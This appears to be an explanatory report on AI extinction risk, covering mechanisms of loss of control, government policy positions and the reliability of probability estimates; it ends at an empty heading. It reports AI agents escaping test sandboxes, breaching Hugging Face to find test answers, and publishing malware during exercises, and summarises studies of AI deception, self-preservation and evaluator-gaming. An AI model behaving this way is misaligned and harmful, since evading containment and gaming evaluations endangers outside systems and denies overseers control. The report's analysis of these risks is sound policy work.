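# Extinction risk from advanced AI: whether governments should act, and who should judge the risk

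## What is the extinction risk that governments are asked to judge?

Extinction risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause, or help people to cause, the death of every human. Discussion centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop. These models write software, answer expert questions in the sciences and increasingly work as agents that choose and carry out the steps of a task a person sets, sometimes over hours or days. Several of the scientists whose research made the technology possible think that future systems could escape human control and cause human extinction. Other scientists and executives find that implausible, or see no value in the probabilities people assign to it.

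### Extinction and recoverable disaster

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count humanity as extinct only when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not count. People live all over the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and some would adapt. Evidence that AI could wreck power grids or the world economy therefore doesn't show that it could cause extinction. Anyone arguing that it could also has to name a mechanism that would kill the survivors.

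Extinction risk is easily confused with catastrophic risk and existential risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but still allows recovery. "Existential" risk includes extinction but also, as the academic review *Extinction of the human species* explains, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Many writers add permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, with no real say over their future. Governments may have good reason to worry about all of these, but the arguments and evidence for each differ.

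Sienicki and Sienicki write F for some hazardous process involving AI, and Q for the probability that humanity avoids extinction if F happens. The chance of extinction by that route is then P(F) × (1 − Q). They give no values for either, so the numbers here are invented. If F has a 10% chance of happening, the chance of extinction is 0.1% when Q is 99% and 10% when Q is zero. Two people who agree on how likely an AI disaster is can therefore differ a hundredfold on how likely extinction is.

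### How AI could lead there

The usual account begins with a failure of alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a model on examples and feedback, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes two ways this goes wrong. Sometimes the training goal is a poor substitute for the real one. In one experiment, feedback made systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. Sometimes the model learns the wrong lesson. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

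The worry is about systems that can plan and for which people are a means or an obstacle. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, gave the example of a system told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that removing people was the best method. A much more intelligent one would understand that its users wanted a better world to live in, but Hinton expects that it would still often take control away from people, because that is an efficient way to get things done. More resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system could adopt them as subgoals that nobody chose. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this does not mean that every capable system must seek power or resist correction.

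Such a system would also need the means to act. Bengio and colleagues point to the access and permissions its users give it, and to how critical the surrounding systems are. An agent with unrestricted access to a cloud-computing platform has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

AI could shorten the time available for catching these problems by speeding up its own development. An OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that current models have greatly sped up coding, and that each improvement makes them more useful for developing the next one. The researcher concedes that other bottlenecks remain, such as interpreting ambiguous experiments and waiting for large ones to finish, and sees no clear trend to extrapolate for any of them.

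Together, these steps lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds to its definition that there is no clear way to regain control. Proponents are least clear about the next step, from loss of control to the death of everyone. The OpenAI researcher calls the outcome impossible to predict but guesses that runaway industrialisation would leave the planet inhospitable to humans.

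Misuse is a separate route to extinction, since a hostile ruler or a terrorist group could give a capable system a murderous goal without any failure of alignment. Biological weapons are the main concern. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The arithmetic above also applies to misuse, since an attack that killed most people would still have to kill the survivors to cause extinction.

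### Who gives the warning, and who rejects it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The head of Anthropic also signed, according to The Decoder's *Existential risk*. The sentence gave no probability or date and proposed no particular measure, which made it easy for people who agreed on little else to sign.

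The warnings of September 2026 were blunter. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human expert.) Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure of competition, not that it was fake. Coxon said researchers carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%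 and wrote of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In a Sky News report that Manx Radio carried, he said that the risk from present models was low and that the danger lay in AI that builds smarter versions of itself.

Hinton then told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*; Donald Trump, asked the same week, said he had no such concerns. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, criticised Hinton's forecasts by name. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Huang complained that Hinton's figure was not based on science or research, and that it was not scientific just because a scientist had given it. Huang has an interest in the matter because Nvidia sells the chips on which the industry runs, but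 his objection still deserves an answer on its merits.

Other sceptics attack the steps of the argument. Bengio and colleagues record two of their objections, that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour before it matters. A third objection, to the last step, is that humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed for AI to wipe out. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, described in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* how his team tried to disprove this hypothesis. The team found that some people would probably survive even if AI launched every warhead in existence. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought that a combination of pathogens could come close to killing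 everyone, with isolated communities as the main obstacle. They found that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but that deliberate mass production of much more potent greenhouse gases could. They concluded that extinction would be very hard for AI to achieve, though not impossible.

Vermeer also holds that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would need to have extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, get people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. Hinton and the OpenAI researcher dispute the first requirement. They argue that people would die as a by-product of some other goal, much as a species can lose its habitat to a building project. If Vermeer is right, most misaligned systems would do damage but leave survivors.

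Laboratory evidence bears mainly on the earlier steps. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than a probability. Most studies pointed towards the danger, but none gave good grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the experiment. The models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, which is old for this field. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never get strong evidence on the most dangerous properties by responsible means, because a realistic test would itself be dangerous.

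Less artificial evidence came in the summer of 2026. In July, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, agents running under reduced safeguards got round the controls that cut them off from the internet, traded information on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to test questions, many of them perhaps unsolvable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks that came up on the board belonged to a set that none of its models had ever solved. Anthropic disclosed four incidents, one from January, in which its Claude models broke into real systems during exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious case, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems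 installed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, also reported an incident of its own. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented these incidents. They are therefore good evidence of weak safeguards, but poor evidence of a path to extinction, because the Claude models kept to the exercises they were given, OpenAI's agents were after test answers and computer access, and OpenAI could quarantine the main model once staff understood what was happening.

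In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and could not yet sustain the autonomous operation that loss of control would require. The Claude runs weaken that reassurance, because they lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. The OpenAI researcher adds that basic precautions would have stopped the agents, but that even someone who knew every mistake in the set-up would not have predicted this particular misbehaviour.

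### Acting without a known probability

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty in which nobody can give a well-founded probability. An insurer can price fire cover using records of thousands of fires, but anyone estimating the chance of extinction from AI has no comparable record, and the existing surveys and forecasts collect people's judgements. In the same BBC interview, which 凤凰网 covered in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), Hinton said that nobody really knows how to produce a sensible estimate, but also that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. These remarks seem inconsistent, but his later reply to Huang helps explain them. He said he was not forecasting, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. Nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning.

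Governments could respond to the risk with measures that range from modest to drastic. They can monitor it by testing models and tracking incidents. They can fund research on alignment and control, which Vermeer recommends even to people who reject the extinction argument, because the same work reduces smaller and more likely harms. They can build resilience through pandemic surveillance, stronger cyber defences and teams that respond when AI agents go wrong; Narayan's statement mentions £115 million for AI biosecurity and for responding to incidents with agents. They can go further and require companies to publish their safety tests or report accidents. Twelve companies published or updated documents on how they manage such risks in 2025, mostly voluntarily, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of these practices by law.

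Licensing would require a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. Hinton compares this to the American drug regulator, which requires evidence of safety before a medicine goes on sale, and he wants regulation to work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. A ban would stop all development beyond some point. Vermeer opposes a ban, arguing that people care a great deal about the benefits of AI and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. An argument strong enough to justify a testing programme may be far too weak to justify a ban, so whether governments should act depends on which measure is being considered.

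Governments have two separate decisions to make. The first is whether to act, which depends on the costs, the lost benefits and how much danger the public will tolerate. The second is whose technical judgement to use on questions such as whether a model can evade monitoring or how quickly AI is speeding up AI research. A government could rely on its own officials, the companies or academics. Vermeer judged extinction possible and still opposed a shutdown, but a minister could accept all of that analysis, value the benefits less, and support one. Similarly, a government can accept Anthropic's account of what its models can do without letting Anthropic decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

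## What have governments said and done about it?

Officials' statements about extinction are a poor guide to what they require of AI companies. Britain's AI minister is very worried that AI could wipe out humanity, but Britain has no AI bill. The European Union has binding safety rules for the most capable models, though its law is written around "systemic risk" rather than extinction. Donald Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026, announced a task force on superintelligence within three weeks, and by November did not object to guardrails.

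### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the European Union. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. They were worried about both misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They did not mention extinction and took on no legal duties. They promised only to study the risks together and to develop national policies, which might differ.

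AISI grew out of those commitments, as Narayan reminded Parliament in September 2026. By signing, the American and Chinese governments both endorsed the view that losing control of AI is a serious danger, although Trump was not president when the United States signed.

### Britain: more alarm, still no bill

By late 2025 British ministers were treating loss of control mainly as a subject for research. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to an MP, Narayan (2025) said that many experts took the possibility seriously and that it "warrants close attention". AISI's job was to gather evidence, partly by tracking capabilities that could help a model evade human control. He also cited the Alignment Project, a consortium that AISI launched to distribute up to £15 million in research grants.

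In a parliamentary debate the same month, Narayan (2025, *AI Safety*) set out the government's approach to regulation. He argued that the government should regulate the vast majority of AI "at the point of use", because that is where the risk arises and where action is most feasible. Data protection, equality, competition and online safety laws already apply to many uses. He would not speculate about a bill, and his reply did not mention extinction.

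Regulation at the point of use suits software that screens job applicants, since the harm happens when an employer relies on it. It works much less well for loss of control, because the incidents of summer 2026 all arose in testing or development environments, before the agents were in ordinary use. In the same speech, Narayan described a new offence covering AI models optimised for child sexual abuse, which showed that the government could regulate a model directly when it wanted to.

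His statement on those incidents in September 2026 did not mention extinction either. He warned of "a significant risk to public safety and national security" if capabilities advanced faster than the means of controlling them. AISI's tests had found that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Most of the measures he listed were cyber defences, including £210 million for public services and £90 million for the wider economy. He also promised to consider whether security guidance and a forthcoming statutory code should cover autonomous systems more fully. Britain would want most of these measures to deal with ordinary hackers, whatever ministers believed about extinction.

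Narayan's remarks on extinction shifted over the autumn. At the Labour Party's conference in late September, he was asked about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He answered that governments have to take it seriously when people in the labs are very worried, and that testing is "good but clearly insufficient" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). But he was more concerned about cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that go beyond their instructions. He said that turning these into an existential question required "quite significant and severe" "logical loops". Days later he told Politics Home that the government had to find a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism" (*There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026).

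By 2 December, Narayan's emphasis had clearly changed. *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026), a Press Association article, reported that he was worried the technology could lead to human extinction. The Taiwanese site 蕃新聞, drawing on his interviews with Times Radio and BBC Radio 4, described him as very worried (*英國人工智慧部長憂AI致人類滅絕*, 2026). He didn't necessarily contradict himself, since someone can think the path to extinction is long and still worry a great deal about it. In the meantime, AISI had warned the Prime Minister in a letter that AI capabilities could outpace control. Narayan's practical advice to listeners, which would be sensible preparation for a disaster that people survive, was to consider opening a second bank account in case AI helped hackers break the encryption that protects financial systems.

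#### Burnham's four guardrails

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has linked his stance on AI to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. At the United Nations on 22 September, he argued that the world must listen to the AI industry's own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to *Burnham*, a Norwegian news report by Teknisk Ukeblad. He said that decisions this fundamental belong to elected governments and are too important to leave to chance.

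He went further on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. Burnham's concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement. The announcement of his plans, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), called this a "dangerous tipping point" and did not mention extinction. It set out four guardrails:

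- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree these standards as a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham admitted the world could not wait for the 2027 summit before acting. The article also says AISI's letter judged that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript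 that the MP Liam Byrne published, those words are Burnham's own interpretation, spoken between two quotations from the letter, which was more cautious.

The guardrails are principles, and much depends on the details negotiators agree on. "Independent experts can check" might mean that a company invites in an evaluator of its choice, or that an inspector has a legal right to enter. Burnham suggested that the experts might be embedded in the labs. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) reports asking him whether companies would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed, because even they were becoming worried about the pace. Their worry is a reason for governments to act, but it doesn't commit any company to letting inspectors in.

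Alongside the guardrails, Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to pursue the technology's opportunities as well as its safety. His office also cited £500 million in the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. That money covers the testing of frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. His office gave no breakdown, so the share related to loss of control could be small. This funding is separate from the almost £500 million that Narayan had announced a year earlier to build up Britain's own AI industry.

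#### Why there is no bill

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation, with duties proportionate to each system's risk. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later, when asked about a bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that ministers have set no timetable.

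A serious argument supports this order. American and Chinese companies lead the development of AI, and as Narayan told Parliament, no country can deal alone with systems that companies build and run across borders. A British limit on training would bind few of the leading developers. But the argument is weaker against rules on testing, disclosure or incident reporting, which Britain could impose on any company that offers a model to British customers. The European Union already does something similar.

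Narayan gave a different reason at the Labour conference, where he claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, so he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He said that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the legal claim to John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position". Training is lawful if the developer owns the material or has a licence for it. A developer who uses unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but is unlikely to have committed a crime.

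Even a real ban of this kind would do little to prevent extinction, because it would not stop training abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. A dangerous model trained in California would still endanger people in Britain.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the legislation furthest along. It would tighten security rules for essential services, extend those rules to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham acknowledged that it does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

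Britain had also held back from an agreement close to its own stated principle. On 21 September, Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reports that Britain had not signed by the next day, although the text called for AI to remain under human control. The text also called for mandatory requirements before a model's release, which Burnham's guardrails do not clearly include. Burnham was presenting Britain as an "honest broker" that week, and he may have thought that staying out would make it easier to play that role with Washington.

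### The United States: winning the race

On 10 September 2026, Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction ("No, I don't have any"). Constantin reports his reason, that the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it failed to win the AI race. He put its lead over China at about a year. Within days he was calling the warnings a hoax. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026) also reports an economic reason, that AI and data centres could become more important to the economy than oil.

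Trump's argument about China does not depend on his claim about the hoax. A president could believe that AI might kill everyone and still refuse to slow down, on the grounds that China would carry on and that a cautious country in the lead is safer than a reckless one. The reply is that a system nobody can control would threaten the country that built it along with everyone else, so being first offers no protection. A lead helps with safety only if the country is prepared to give up some of it to be careful.

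Hours before Burnham spoke, Trump said at the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The White House also reportedly told G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global regulations, which is a direct obstacle to the Manchester Compact.

His tone softened after that. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026). A task force can advise and coordinate, but it cannot by itself impose duties on companies. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks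 can be managed...* (November 2026). Burnham used the word "guardrails" for his own proposals and credited Trump. But on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

Members of Congress from both parties want the federal government to do more. In September 2025 the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, and the programme would examine dangers including loss of control. An earlier bipartisan bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024, would have created an office in the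 Commerce Department to review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. It lapsed when that Congress ended, weeks after the bill was introduced. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill will lapse too unless both houses pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. California and New York have passed their own laws requiring large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks.

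### The European Union, China and Canada

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Statement on AI Risk, including its reference to extinction, in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. The EU's AI Act, which became law the following year, uses the broader idea of systemic risk, and lawmakers gave loss of control and models that copy themselves as examples. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching them. In September 2026 the Commission called for global rules, ahead of a planned meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

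Chinese officials have warned directly about losing control of AI. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI might acquire resources on its own, replicate itself and try to seize control from humans. A second version a year later added a principle of guarding against loss of control. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a balance between development and security and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. None of this binds developers. China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for some public services, but they mostly cover what those services produce and do not limit how capable a model may become. These documents offer little support for Trump's picture of a rival that would race on regardless, though he may still be right about China's conduct.

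Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, responded to Coxon's resignation on 9 September 2026 by saying that there were "real concerns" about AI's negative consequences, but that such warnings weren't new and that regulatory and technical solutions existed. The regulatory solutions he cited were privacy legislation and a new regulator with the power to hold big companies to account, and the technical ones were government spending on AI safety and Yoshua Bengio's research (CP24, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*, 2026). A privacy regulator can control how companies use personal data, but that has little to do with whether anyone can switch off a misbehaving system. Canada's decision to join the Norwegian and Finnish initiative addresses that danger more directly.

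### Positions compared

| Government | Is the risk acknowledged? | Reason given for its approach | Main measures | Binding on frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes; the AI minister is worried about extinction (December 2026) | AI may outrun human control; the risks cross borders, so international principles come first | AISI testing, research funding, cyber defences, a Cabinet committee, the proposed Manchester Compact | No; no timetable for an AI bill |
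| United States | Extinction dismissed (September 2026); "bad elements" conceded (November 2026) | Staying ahead of China; economic growth | Super Intelligence Force | Not from the task force; federal bills proposed, some state laws passed |
| European Union | Extinction warning quoted by the Commission's president (2023); loss of control recognised in law | The most capable models carry systemic risks | AI Act; a call for global rules (September 2026) | Yes, with fines |
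| China | Loss of control, yes (2024 and 2025) | Balancing development and security | Governance framework; rules for public AI services | Framework no; rules on public services yes |
| Canada | "Real concerns" (September 2026), with no stated view on extinction | Regulatory and technical solutions exist | Planned privacy regulator, safety research, the Norwegian and Finnish initiative | Not yet |

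## Can estimates of the probability of extinction guide policy?

The warnings that ministers had to answer in September 2026 often included a percentage estimate of the risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records some estimates well above Evan Hubinger's 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI, for example, gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates come from individuals who chose to speak out. When researchers have questioned larger groups, the typical answer has ranged from under 0.5% to about 50%, depending on whom they asked and how.

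### The main estimates

The most elaborate attempt so far to estimate the probability of extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. They worked through four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. A correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, so on such questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

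The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Opinions also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Months of argument, with money at stake, changed few minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

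The best-known survey is the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that has polled the field since 2016. It questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October of that year. In one version of the question about extinction, it asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

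Another version of the question named humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the median answer was 10%. This version should have received the lower estimate, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could bring about the outcome. Different researchers answered the two versions, which may explain part of the gap. But if a change of wording can double the median, many respondents probably had no settled estimate.

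The survey's figures also can't be compared directly with the tournament's, because the researchers answered a question about extinction and disempowerment together, with no deadline. A minister who quoted 5% as the researchers' estimate of extinction would overstate what they said.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that the framing of the questions inflated the answers. Others suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace, who has led the survey four times, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate how robust it is because they misunderstand its method. But even from a flawless sample, a government would learn only what AI researchers believe, and it would still need some reason to think that they can judge the probability of extinction.

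Newer polls have put the question to other groups, with very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% before anyone had spoken. The organisers had added the qualifier "unimpeded" to the question, and they note that the audience was self-selected. Fifty-nine people at a 2026 summit on existential risk, many of them leaders in AI safety, gave a median of 25%.

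Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' had. This agreement shouldn't be treated as a consensus, because Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had already published. In 18% of their explanations, they referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave higher figures, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This might mean that more capable systems have some information about their own abilities, but Kauk says the data don't show this. Until someone withholds the published estimates from a model's training and asks the question again, a government has no reason to count the models' answers as additional evidence.

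| Who answered | When | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, general wording | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, loss-of-control wording | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |
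| Attendees of a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Published March 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 40–60% |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think governments should set all such figures aside. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail here. They don't claim that probabilities for unique events are meaningless. They also accept that forecasting works well in some fields, and they don't object to AI forecasts as an academic exercise.

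Induction means estimating a risk from past cases, as insurers do. Forecasters call the set of comparable cases a reference class, and choosing one always takes judgement. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, noted that a Greek exit from the euro had no exact precedent but still resembled failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties and forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

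A forecaster with no precedents might instead deduce a probability from a trusted theory, as scientists can for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can calculate how frequency falls with size and extrapolate to impacts larger than any observed. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Together, the two calculations give a probability of catastrophe. No comparable theory exists for AI, because the unknowns are technical progress and how people will govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates rest on much weaker assumptions and don't address loss of control.

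That leaves subjective probability, where forecasters give a number that reflects their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament participants gave and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. For example, AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they say it gives a forecaster's hunch no more authority than anyone else's.

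They also suspect that the hunches are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They concede that there may be biases in the other direction too, but they find these less persuasive and leave them out because whoever wants to restrict others bears the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for deciding who must justify a law, but it can't show that the estimates are too high, which would require weighing the biases on both sides.

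### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to challenge the argument that forecasters who can't explain their numbers should be trusted because they have been right before. Two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows the true probability and reports it. G knows it too but never reports less than 1%. For a one-in-a-million event, F says one in a million and G says 1%, which is ten thousand times too high.

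Their scores will be almost identical. The logarithmic score, for example, is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and F and G do equally well on the rest. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, F's expected advantage is about ε/4 on each of those rare events, and so about ε²/4, or 0.000025, per event overall.

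Chance affects the scores far more than F's advantage does. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at roughly 0.1, so the random error in an average over N events is about √(0.1/N). It takes about 160 million events to shrink this error to the size of F's advantage. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, F's advantage falls to about ε³/3 and the number of events needed rises to nearly a trillion.

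Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude that a systematic overestimate of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". Much of the difficulty comes from their set-up, in which F and G answer different questions, nearly all about ordinary events. Suppose instead that both forecasters answer the same 1,000 questions, about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. About five of the events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. F would get the better logarithmic score more than 90% of the time.

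So a long enough list of rare events could expose G. But nobody has a thousand settled questions remotely similar to AI extinction, and skill at predicting rare floods or bank failures might not carry over to it. The objection still holds in practice, but much more because there is no reference class than because of the arithmetic.

Narayanan and Kapoor's related argument about scoring is weaker. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is unlimited, so they expect cautious forecasters to report the upper end of their range. But forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of their range, weighted by how likely they think each value is. Someone torn equally between 0.01% and 1% would report about 0.5%, fifty times the lower figure. That average is also the right number for weighing expected harm, so a government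 wouldn't need to correct it.

### Must the state be able to explain its number?

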